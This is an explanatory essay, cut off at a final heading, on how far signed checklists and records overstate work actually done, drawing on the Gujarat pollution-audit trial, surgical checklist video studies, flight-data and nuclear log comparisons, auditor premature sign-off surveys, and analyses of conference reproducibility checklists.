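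With the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 473 plants in two industrial regions to the old system or a new one, and ran the trial for two years. Under the new system:

- a random draw decided which auditor went to which plant;
- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- engineers from independent colleges re-measured 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks (these visits are called back-checks);
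- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also had a sample of plants under the old system back-checked towards the end of the second year, to see what its auditors did. The trial therefore compares two systems running side by side, not the same plants before and after a reform.

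Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from their boilers, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The researchers chose the back-checked plants partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so the sample was not purely random, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to sampling.

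The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly five percentage points, but auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulates, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better auditors joining the scheme would not explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

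Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, but evidence from outside the randomised comparison gives some clues about their effects. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at old-system plants, perhaps because they now expected one there too. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to have done much, since the same audit firms went on misreporting at their old-system plants.

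About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. A few old-system plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 0.5% of readings reduces it to 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

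This pattern fits the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants slightly above it. An honest report therefore mattered to plants far above the limit but changed little for those just over it.

In the inspection game, re-testing a machine rarely exposed a skipped check. In the Gujarat trial, about 44% of back-checked readings under the old system were over the limit, so an auditor who invented a compliant reading had a good chance of being wrong. Auditors also had to report numbers, which could reveal two signs of invention that "yes" answers would have hidden. A back-check could expose an invented number even at a plant that complied, and the large number of readings just under the limit would have looked suspicious before anyone took a second measurement.

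### Which design claims have experimental support

| Claim | Support in these experiments |
|---|---|
| A separate "yes" and "no" for each item gets people to consider more of the list | Good, but only in surveys; Smyth and colleagues did not test accuracy |
| Signing at the top makes answers more honest than signing at the bottom | None; Kristal and colleagues found no effect in six studies |
| An honesty statement makes answers more honest than having none | Mixed |
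| A compulsory checklist improves the work when nobody compares it with the work | Very little; Hair and colleagues found one clear improvement among 38 items |
| Random assignment of auditors, central pay, back-checks and accuracy pay together reduce false reports | Strong, from the single trial by Duflo and colleagues |
| Any one of those four changes would be enough | Untested |

These trials did not test several popular ideas: requiring a written reason for each answer, requiring a photograph, and removing pre-filled answers. The closest evidence on written reasons is IICARus, where authors had to add a page number and the papers hardly improved. Writing a sentence of explanation takes more thought than adding a page number, but it would probably make as little difference if nobody read it. Photographs are more like Gujarat's pollution readings because a second person can compare them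 with the real thing, but they would still depend on somebody doing so.

The check-all lists suggest a risk with pre-filled answers. When a student overlooked an option, it stayed blank, which a reader would take as "no". On a form pre-filled with "yes", an item that an engineer overlooks would stay "yes", which is the more dangerous mistake wherever "yes" lets the work go ahead. That is a reason to remove the default even without a trial, since doing so adds only a few clicks.

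## Hospital, cockpit and plant records compared with what was done

A second engineer could expose a false pollution reading in Gujarat by measuring the same chimney, but many checks leave nothing to measure again. After an operation, for example, nobody can tell from the patient whether the team paused beforehand to confirm her name. Researchers therefore compare the record with evidence the signer didn't write, such as an observer's notes, a video, flight recorder data or a door log. The record usually shows more work than this evidence does, and the size of the difference depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a completed check.

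### What counts as a completed surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Teams go through it at sign-in (before the anaesthetic), time-out (just before the first incision) and sign-out (before the patient leaves the theatre). The original has 19 items, and many hospitals adapt it. Staff are supposed to say the items aloud to one another, so a tick should mean the team discussed that item.

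Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, found 100% compliance when they audited the patient notes at their own institution, but 3.5% when they watched operations. The low figure needn't mean that teams ignored the checklist. If an observer counts only fully completed checklists, a team that completes each of 19 items 84% of the time, with each item independent of the others, will comply in fewer than 4% of operations.

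The institution then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and publicity campaign, coached staff and adjusted the process in response to their comments. Observed compliance rose to 63% over five rounds. Because there was no comparison group and several changes were made at once, nobody can say which of them worked. The patient notes were already at 100%, so they couldn't have shown any of the improvement. A laminated sheet that staff wipe clean also leaves no record to file, so a hospital that adopts one needs another way to know whether teams use it.

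*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) gives separate figures for stages that a single compliance rate combines. It covers 294 observed operations in five UK hospitals, where official audits tended to show high compliance. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 operations (87%) but a sign-out in only 26 (9%). The time-out covered all the required information in 141 of the 294 operations (48%). A hospital could truthfully report either 87% or 48% for time-outs, depending on whether "done" meant attempted or completed.

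Older studies show the same ambiguity. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review of research through 2014, covers 13 studies of compliance. In eight of them, teams began the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion rates across the literature ranged from 28% to 85%. In the study that reported 85% completion, direct observation found an accuracy of only 54%.

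*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with recordings of the same 45 operations in one gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen. The theatre had an OR Black Box, a system that records video, sound and equipment data. The local checklist's 28 items appear only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticks them for the whole team. The researchers counted an item as completed if somebody said it aloud in the right phase. By that standard, teams completed 47% of items on average, while the checklist records showed 89%.

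The gap varied enormously from item to item, as this selection shows.

| Item | Said aloud at the right time (of 45 operations) | Ticked in the record (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Risk of inhaling stomach contents | 30 | 31 |
| Antibiotics needed or not | 5 | 31 |
| Anaesthesia machine and drugs checked | 1 | 31 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 15 | 42 |
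| Site of the operation marked | 0 | 29 |
| Surgical field sterile | 0 | 40 |

Some of these gaps come from the strict standard. The video showed that staff had checked the anaesthesia machine but hadn't announced the check. They counted the instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to meet the standard. A tick for the count correctly recorded that somebody had counted, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that nothing had gone missing since.

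The published item figures allow a rough estimate of how much the strict video standard widens the gap between ticked and completed items. Across 45 operations there were 1,260 items to complete, if the nine operations without a sign-out count as missing all its items. Nurses ticked 1,086 of them, and teams completed 541 by the video standard, a difference of 545. Staff probably did four items silently or early: the machine check, the check of the pulse oximeter (a sensor for blood oxygen), the patient's position and the count. If every team gets credit for these four, the difference falls to 382, so the strict standard explains at least 30% of the gap. It may explain much more, since staff can also look at a mark on the skin without saying so.

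Nurses probably ticked five of the sign-in items, including antibiotics, expected blood loss and the machine check, as a block. In 31 operations the nurse ticked all five, and in the other 14 the nurse ticked none. On the video, the least mentioned of these items came up in one operation and the most mentioned in 30, so separate judgements would be unlikely to match so exactly. The record also missed some work that was done, since teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud at every sign-in but nurses ticked that item only 39 times.

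*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using the same recording system at one Belgian centre. Staff reported completing 95.5% of time-out items in 212 operations inside blood vessels, but video reviewers saw them complete 46.8%. Teams never began a time-out in about 12% of the operations. If the reported average covers all 212, staff must have ticked items for time-outs that didn't happen, because blank forms for those operations would have limited the average to about 88% at most.

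Commenting on that study in *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good figures. They also note that teams followed the electronic checklist less closely than the paper one, but communicated about equally well with both.

### Second signatures on drugs

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, notes that in practice this ranges from two separate verifications to one nurse confirming what the other has already suggested, and the chart looks the same either way. Staff may also disagree about what the second signature covers. Under the policy of one English hospital trust described in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature was meant to confirm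 the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses had discussed the incorrect step and accepted it. A video reviewer asking only whether the nurses had checked that step would have marked the check as completed. Comparing records with recordings therefore reveals skipped checks but misses those that were done and failed to catch an error.

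### Which checks people leave out

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine trainee doctors through 180 consultations in two American emergency departments. Trained observers noted each physical examination, and audio recorders captured the doctors' questions. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time.

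According to their notes, the doctors asked patients about a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap comes from a stock sentence in 97 of the 177 notes saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers read as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54%.

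For physical examinations, the researchers tested only entries that implied a visible act, the equivalent of act claims on a checklist, and left out pure state claims. They tested "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored", which could come from a glance. Observers confirmed 53% of the entries tested.

The doctors seem to have mostly done the examinations that bore on the patient's complaint and filled in the others. For patients with an abdominal or urinary complaint, observers saw no matching examination for 3 of the 55 abdominal or genital examinations in the notes (5%), compared with 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations (82%). The US government had tied payment to documentation since the 1990s, which gave doctors a reason to fill in the extra examinations, and software could supply standard text.

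The doctors were guessing which checks mattered, like the engineer who skips the items that are almost certainly fine. In a cockpit, such a guess can turn out wrong after hundreds of uneventful flights.

### Flight recorders and door logs

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people on board died. The pilots hadn't released the gust lock, which holds the rudder, ailerons and elevators still while the aircraft is parked, so the jet couldn't take off. The manufacturer's checklist tells pilots to move all three controls from stop to stop after starting the engines, which would have revealed that the lock was still engaged.

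A recorder on board held data from the previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the pilots had made a complete control check before two of them and a partial check, moving one or two of the controls fully, before 16. Before the other 157, they had not moved any control through its full range. Even a partial check would have exposed the gust lock, because the lock holds all three controls.

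Pilots normally confirm this check aloud and do not sign for it, so the closest thing to a signed record was the operator's safety certification. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and outside auditors had passed the company in 2010 and 2012 under a voluntary industry scheme. The 2012 auditor confirmed that the checklists existed and that yearly simulator tests covered the pilots' use of them, but did not observe a flight because none was scheduled. The company had no programme for reviewing its flight data.

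The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out whether other crews did the same. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. It counted a check as complete only if every required surface had moved fully in both directions, with an allowance for sensor error. Crews made no valid check of any surface before 2.0% of flights and an incomplete check before another 15.6%. The Bedford pilots were extreme by comparison, having moved no surface fully before 90% of their flights. The combined 17.7% covers lapses of very different seriousness, from stopping slightly short on the rudder to checking nothing.

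Flights with no check fell from 2.8% before the accident to 1.5% after it. NBAA suggests that pilots may have reacted to the investigators' preliminary report. The decline may have begun earlier, though, because the worst month by far (6.3%) was January 2013, more than a year before the accident. The rate of incomplete checks showed no clear change, and in the three months after the final report 17.6% of flights still lacked a complete check. Only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight-data programme at the time. Those operators had chosen to have their flights monitored, so crews elsewhere may well have done worse.

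The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (April 1992) warned nuclear plant licence holders that mechanics, technicians and operators at several plants may have falsified their logs. Later inspections compared logs with computer records from security doors. A logged tour of a room is doubtful if the computer has no record of the worker entering. The NRC reported at least one discrepancy at about 30 sites. Several companies found that auxiliary operators on routine rounds, fire-watch contractors and radiation-protection technicians had kept incomplete or inaccurate records.

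That count of sites is a poor measure of how many entries were false. Suppose one log entry in 1,000 is false at every plant. A plant that compares 100 entries has about a 10% chance of finding a discrepancy, and a plant that compares 2,000 has an 86% chance. The NRC warned against comparing plants because they differed in how many areas had computerised access, and some companies had greatly enlarged their samples after finding a first discrepancy. Door records can also show that a worker never entered a room during a tour, but not whether a worker who did enter looked at the gauge.

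### Observers, small samples and unpublished results

People tend to work more carefully when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. It would usually make these gaps look smaller, because careful work raises the observed figure while the recorded figure is already close to 100%. Some of the studies also limited the effect. Berdahl and colleagues concealed their purpose, and the Copenhagen theatre had been using its recording system for nearly a year. The Bedford pilots had no reason to think anyone was reading their flight data.

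Observers can also miss work, which would make the gap look too large. A doctor may examine a patient while no observer is in the room, or notice something in a way that a student observer wouldn't recognise. Berdahl and colleagues partly offset this by counting in the doctors' favour. If a symptom could belong to several body systems, they assigned it to give the highest total for the recording and the lowest for the notes. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose. If those three had the least accurate notes, the published figures understate how inaccurate the whole group's notes were.

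Single-site samples limit the findings more seriously. The 95% confidence interval for the Copenhagen video score, 43% to 50%, allows for chance differences between operations in one theatre but not for differences between hospitals, which can be large. Among the five hospitals in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, the share of time-outs that covered all the information ranged from 15% to 83%. Poor compliance also appears in larger samples. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained observers at ten hospitals submitted 854 observations, which again showed shortfalls, although hospitals in the state had described the checklist as standard practice.

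Nobody knows how many comparisons went unpublished. A hospital whose records matched its practice would have little to report, and one with an embarrassing gap might choose not to publish. Researchers scored the Copenhagen recordings at Surgical Safety Technologies, which makes the OR Black Box and promotes the Belgian results on its website. The company sells operating-room video, so it benefits from evidence that paperwork is unreliable. Still, Brown and colleagues found an even larger gap by watching in person. The aviation figures are less exposed to selective publication, because the NTSB had recommended in advance that the association give its members the results.

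The evidence is good enough for a manager to expect that a near-perfect record overstates the work done, but it doesn't supply a correction factor. To measure the gap in a particular ward or plant, a manager will have to watch or record some of the work there.

### The dispute over Ontario

Unreliable records also affect research on whether checklists help. The WHO's original study followed about 7,800 patients in eight countries and reported 48% fewer deaths and 37% fewer complications after hospitals introduced the checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a study of about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after. Hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations, but the researchers found no effect on deaths or complications.

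Critics replied that the hospitals had reported the 98% figure themselves. According to Møller and colleagues, critics also objected that most hospitals had used the WHO form without adapting it, that staff had received educational material but no formal training, and that the study period was short. Lucian Leape argued that the checklist depends on behavior and culture in the operating room, and that ticking boxes is not enough.

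Overstated compliance can make a useful checklist look ineffective. Suppose that using the checklist properly cuts complications by 30% and that ticking the form without doing the checks has no effect. If teams use it properly in 98% of operations, complications across the hospital fall by 29%. If they do so in 47%, the fall is 14%, and in 9%, it is less than 3%, which a study could easily miss.

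The critics had no observations from Ontario. Gaps found in Copenhagen or Belgium make the 98% figure untrustworthy, but they don't establish that Ontario's surgical teams were skipping the checklist. For consistency, the same doubt should apply to favourable results that rest on self-reported use, since something else that changed at the same time might have caused the improvement.

Making the checklist compulsory in Ontario and collecting reports of near-total use produced no measurable improvement within three months. Similarly, in a trial at PLOS ONE, a compulsory checklist for animal research barely changed the papers. Neither result shows whether the checks would help if people carried them out.

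*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking drugs leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define or examine how closely nurses followed independent checking, so a finding of no difference could mean that a second check doesn't help or that the second nurse never made one.

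Comparing patients by recorded compliance can also exaggerate the checklist's benefit. In a rushed emergency, staff are more likely to leave the form incomplete, and the patient is more likely to do badly. Complete forms would then go with better outcomes even if the checklist had no effect. Reviewing recordings of operations solves only part of this problem. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of operating-room recordings that linked better checklist performance with better patient outcomes, but a well-run team may do well on both for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign hospitals to different ways of using the checklist and observe what the teams did in each group.

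## What signers admit, and what their completed forms show

An observer in an operating theatre sees only one team in a morning, and few organisations will pay for many such visits. It is cheaper to ask signers, in confidence, how often they have signed for work they didn't do, or to check completed forms for answers that can't be right. Auditing researchers have run such surveys since the 1970s, and computing researchers have recently analysed tens of thousands of checklist answers from scientific conferences.

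### Auditors on their own false sign-offs

An auditor examines a company's accounts on behalf of the people who rely on them. The auditor works through a written list of steps, such as asking a sample of customers to confirm what they owe, and signs for each step after completing it. The audit firm sets a time budget for each part of the work.

Bernardi and Arnold (1996), in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, trace the research back to a 1978 study by Rhode. Most of the American accountants in that study had at some time signed for a required step without performing it or covering it through another step. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed 409 staff of the Big Eight, the largest accounting firms of the time, by questionnaire. In that survey, 85% said they had never, very rarely or rarely signed off prematurely, which sounds milder than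 Rhode's result.

According to Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002), in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, the same questionnaires also showed that about 58% of Raghunathan's auditors had signed off prematurely at some point in their careers. Together, this and the earlier figure imply that 42% had never done it, about 43% had done it rarely or very rarely, and 15%, or some 60 people, had done it more often.

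Raghunathan's respondents most often said they signed off prematurely because they thought the step wasn't essential or they were short of time. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do so, and their most common reason was that the risk was low. Arnold and colleagues also cite a 1996 survey of British auditors by Willett and Page. When asked why they would consider irregular methods, 60.5% of the auditors gave budget pressure as a reason, 41.1% unimportant work and 30.3% boring work.

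Like an engineer who skips items that are almost certainly fine, the senior auditors skipped steps they thought were low-risk. They may often have been right, but neither they nor the survey could show it. An auditor who skips a step doesn't find out what it would have uncovered, so one who judges risk poorly can keep believing their judgment is good.

### Why the rates differ

The main figures in this literature range from 15% to 78%. Two come from studies that Arnold and colleagues summarise. McNair (1991) asked 150 junior accountants about ways of meeting a time budget, and Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997) surveyed audit seniors, the rank below manager.

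| Study | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode | 1,526 US accountants | Ever signed for a step they hadn't performed | A majority |
| Raghunathan | 409 Big Eight staff | Ever signed off prematurely | 58% |
| Raghunathan | The same 409 | Did so more often than "rarely" | 15% |
| McNair | 150 junior staff | Did so "rarely" or "frequently" | 20.7% |
| Reckers and colleagues | US seniors | Did so at least once in the past year | 78% |

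Surveys that ask whether auditors have ever signed off falsely can produce high percentages even when false signatures are rare. If every auditor signed 500 steps a year and one signature in 1,000 were false, at random, about 39% of auditors would have at least one false sign-off in a given year, and 92% would have one within five years. The reader of a form needs to know the share of signatures that are false, but most of these surveys measure the share of people who have signed falsely.

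The wording of the questions also affects the answers. McNair listed ten behaviours, and 35.3% of the accountants admitted to superficial review, which was listed separately from premature sign-off. Raghunathan's definition covered signing before completing all the required procedures, so an auditor who had done half a step might have counted it there but chosen the milder "superficial review" on McNair's list. McNair's accountants were also junior and had had less time to sign off prematurely even once.

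Fewer accountants admitted to the practices on McNair's list that carried heavier official penalties. Of those surveyed, 79.3% admitted moving hours between tasks, which firms didn't punish, 60% admitted accepting a weak explanation from a client, which could lead to counselling, and 20.7% admitted premature sign-off, which could lead to dismissal. Accountants may do less of what firms punish, admit less of it, or both, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

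### Asking about other people, or tossing a coin

Researchers can get around people's reluctance to confess by asking about somebody else. Bernardi and Arnold gave 494 auditors at five large American firms a short story about an audit senior whose request for more time is refused, and asked how likely the senior was to take each of four courses. On average, the auditors gave 32.8% to finishing the work and reporting all the hours, and 41.3% to finishing it and reporting only some of them. The remaining 26% was split between finishing the work while reporting no overtime, and signing off with the work unfinished when the budget ran out. The auditors thought signing off was the less likely of these two, so its share was below 13%.

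Bernardi and Arnold chose this method because they distrusted direct questions and because people tend to attribute their own behaviour to their peers. In a 1986 study by Margheim and Pany, auditors rated themselves less likely than a typical assistant to sign off prematurely in all 16 situations. Bernardi and Arnold sum up the attitude as "I would not sin, but other auditors would." Third-person answers may also be inaccurate, since people can judge their colleagues too harshly.

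Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997), in *A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs using the direct and the randomized response methods*, tried to protect the people answering by using a randomised response method. A chance device decides whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, and the researcher never learns which. The researcher can still estimate the group's average. Suppose a coin sends half the group to "How many steps did you sign off prematurely last year?" and the other half to a harmless question whose answers are known to average 2. If all the answers average 6, the answers to the sensitive question must average 10, because half of 10 plus half of 2 is 6.

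With this protection, auditors reported an average of almost ten premature sign-offs each over a year. Those who answered directly reported significantly fewer. If an auditor signs 500 steps a year, ten would be 2%, though a few people who did it constantly may have raised the average. Most of the other surveys asked directly, so their figures are probably too low.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that the problem may be getting worse, since 58% admitted to it in 1991 and 78% in 1997. The comparison is weak because the 58% covers whole careers and all ranks, while the 78% covers a single year and only seniors, who may have the most to admit. A single year should give a lower figure than a whole career, so something besides the period must differ, and it could as easily be the method of asking as the behaviour. Bernardi and Arnold, writing a year before the 78% figure appeared, thought the frequency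 had stayed roughly constant since Rhode's study.

Even in an anonymous survey, people can report only the false sign-offs that they remember and recognise as false. An engineer who ticks "yes" without checking, because test machines are always isolated, doesn't think of that as signing for work not done, and would honestly answer "never".

### Hidden hours, and what firms do about false sign-offs

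The auditors Bernardi and Arnold studied thought the most likely course was to finish the work and hide some of the hours. The audit itself is then sound, but the time record understates how long the step takes. Planners use that record to set the next year's budget, which comes out too short and gives the next auditor more reason to sign without finishing the work.

Hyatt and Prawitt (2011), in *The Organizational Response to the Discovery of False Sign-Off*, surveyed auditors about actual cases of false sign-off they had discovered. They asked what kinds the auditors had found and how often, what the auditors did about them and why, and how the firm finally responded. People have less reason to hide someone else's false sign-off than their own, but such a survey misses every case that nobody discovered. Hyatt and Prawitt cite earlier experiments and interviews suggesting that the practice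 may persist partly because firms, although they prohibit it, don't discourage it enough when they find it.

In the inspection game, a more lenient response means the auditor has to inspect more items. When an engineer caught skipping a one-hour test lost 20 hours, inspecting slightly more than 5% of items was enough to deter skipping. If the usual response is a quiet word that the engineer minds as much as losing two hours, the auditor would have to inspect more than half of all items.

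### Outside approval of software changes

Many software companies try to reduce the risk of a bad change by requiring someone outside the team to sign off before it goes live. This is often a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. One reason is a common regulatory rule, segregation of duties, which requires someone other than the author to approve a change.

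*Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, reports that approval by outsiders harms delivery performance. The researchers also found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in the live system. The analysis appeared in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim that used surveys of software organisations from 2014 to 2017. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post from Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the book's conclusion that approval by an outside manager or board "simply doesn't work" to make live systems more stable.

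A missing correlation can't support a claim that strong. Octopus Deploy itself notes that companies sometimes set up these boards after a series of failed deployments. Suppose companies with a board would have a 15% failure rate without it, companies with no board have a 10% rate, and the board prevents a third of failures. Both groups would then report 10%, and a survey would find no connection even though the boards prevented failures. DORA's figures also depend on what respondents say about their own organisations.

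*When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, an article by the consultancy Team Topologies, adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That figure is weak evidence about safety, because DORA's delivery measures include how often a team releases and how long a change takes. A slow approval process therefore lowers an organisation's performance whether or not it catches any problems.

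Still, one would expect no visible benefit if approvers mostly read the author's own description of the change. DORA's surveys record whether an approval step exists but not what the approver did before signing, and most studies of double-checking drugs in hospitals have the same weakness. These results shouldn't reassure a company that relies on such approvals, but they don't prove that a board that actually tested changes would be useless.

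### 73,922 answers from one conference

Completed forms avoid the problem of reluctant respondents, because people filled them in for another purpose. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists of all the papers it accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these forms. A language model helped extract the answers, and the researchers found three errors when they checked 71 forms by hand.

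Authors in the main track, which had 1,809 of the papers, answered "yes" 57.8% of the time, "no" 11.3% and N/A 30.9%. Answers were similar for the other papers, which were in a companion track called Findings, with 32.4% N/A.

The form's rules make N/A the easiest answer. On the detailed questions, authors must cite a section of the paper to answer "yes" and explain or supply what is missing to answer "no", but N/A needs no justification. NeurIPS lets N/A mean either "not applicable" or "not available", but asks for a reason. Many of the N/A answers are surely correct, since five of the 18 detailed questions concern human annotators or research subjects, which many papers don't have. Others are harder to interpret. Among the questions about code, data and models, authors chose N/A most often when asked whether they had checked their data for personal information or offensive content. Jinnath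 and Zhao point out that this could mean the data needed no such protection, or that nobody checked.

#### Reasons for answering "no"

Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 "no" answers that called for a justification. Authors left 213 of these justifications empty and wrote ten words or fewer in 721. The researchers classed both groups, 44.9% of the total, as inadequate. In their abstract, they call these answers "poor or bad-faith".

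A blank justification is plainly a failure, but length is a poor measure of the others. The paper's example of a brief justification is "Not applicable to our work." Its example of an adequate one, at 16 words, says that the authors neither release nor use datasets or models, so licensing does not apply. Both are reasons to answer N/A, which the authors should have chosen instead of "no". The researchers' appendix also gives an example of a properly explained "no", which says that the authors used the materials under their original licence. That statement is eight words long, so it would be inadequate by the researchers' own word count.

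Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word justification can be good, yet they recommend a minimum word count for future forms. That would get rid of the empty boxes but would probably also produce a lot of padding.

#### Answers that contradict each other

The checklist groups its detailed questions under general ones. For example, authors first say whether they used or created any code, data or models, and then answer questions about licences, documentation and so on. An author who answers "no" or N/A to the general question shouldn't answer "yes" to any question under it, but this happened at least once in 281 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings papers. Of the 281 main-track papers, 171 had a contradiction in the part about code, data and models.

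The paper's abstract instead reports contradictions in 6% of all checklists, but that figure doesn't appear in the body. Pooling the two tracks gives about 16.6%, so the 6% may be a typo for 16%. The 15.5% figure is the better one to use because it is supported by counts.

If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without opening the paper. The contradiction doesn't show which one, or why. An author might read "use or create" as "create", answer "no", and then conscientiously describe the licence of a dataset someone else had made.

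Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the general one. This would remove the contradictions but leave some of the mistakes behind them. An author who misread the general question would skip the whole group, and the reader would see only a "no", without a contradiction to suggest that something was wrong.

#### Pointers that lead nowhere in particular

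Authors who answer "yes" must cite section numbers as evidence, and these references vary a lot in quality. The median form cited each section about 2.25 times. On 132 forms, the average was more than four, and the worst had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some repetition is natural because a methods section may well answer several questions, but a reviewer would have to read long passages to confirm one answer.

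Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their "Limitations" section as evidence that they had discussed potential risks, when the section covered only technical shortcomings. They didn't count how often this happened, so the share of "yes" answers that the cited sections support is still unknown. Nobody in the IICARus trial checked the page numbers that authors gave against their papers, either.

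### Uniform answers, and the claims that reviewers could check

Some authors give the same answer to every question. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 forms from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. The forms used an earlier checklist that asked whether papers included details such as running times and links to code. On 848 forms (8.2%), every answer was the same. Of these, 664 were all "yes", 94 were all N/A and one was all "no". The other 89 were blank, all from the one conference that allowed blanks.

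Acceptance rates suggest that many all-"yes" forms weren't honest, though a thorough paper could include everything on the list. Across the four conferences, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that answering "yes" to everything was simply the quickest way to complete a compulsory form. Hasty authors may also write weaker papers, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that any particular answer was false.

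The checklist contained an attention check, an item asking for a clear description of the method or model, which almost every paper should have. Authors answered "yes" to it 96.3% of the time. The item can catch people who answer "no" or N/A to everything, but not the much larger group who answer "yes" to everything. Catching them would require an item whose right answer is "no", and such items cause mistakes of their own when they are rare.

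The authors' written comments on the forms show that honest people also used the answers differently. Some chose "no" when an item didn't apply to their work. Among authors who planned to release their code only after acceptance, some answered "yes" to the question about code, some "no" and some "N/A".

NeurIPS 2019 is a rare case where checklist answers can be compared with what reviewers saw. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors said they had provided code when they submitted. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The other 28.5% is an uncertain estimate of false "yes" answers, because reviewers can overlook a link. Whether code was provided is also about the easiest claim on the form to check. Confirming that code exists does not show that it works, and reviewers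 said they had looked at the code in only 2,255 of their 5,298 reports that it was available.

Magnusson and colleagues applied the same discount to their own data, in which 45.9% of papers claimed to link to code, and estimated that about 33% actually did. The discount also weakens their evidence that the checklist improved reporting. They compared authors' checklist answers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found that eight of ten items appeared more often in the later papers. Only the later figures are self-reported, so generous answers may account for some of the rise.

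The NeurIPS 2019 forms also contain doubtful N/A answers. For 36% of papers, authors answered that error bars, which show how much a result varies, were not applicable. Yet for 89% of papers, they answered that the paper described how they ran their experiments. Even if the other 11% all answered N/A for error bars, at least 25% of all papers had experiments and gave the same answer. A few of those may have had a good reason. For the rest, N/A presumably meant that the authors hadn't calculated any error bars.

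### An AI assistant that read the answers

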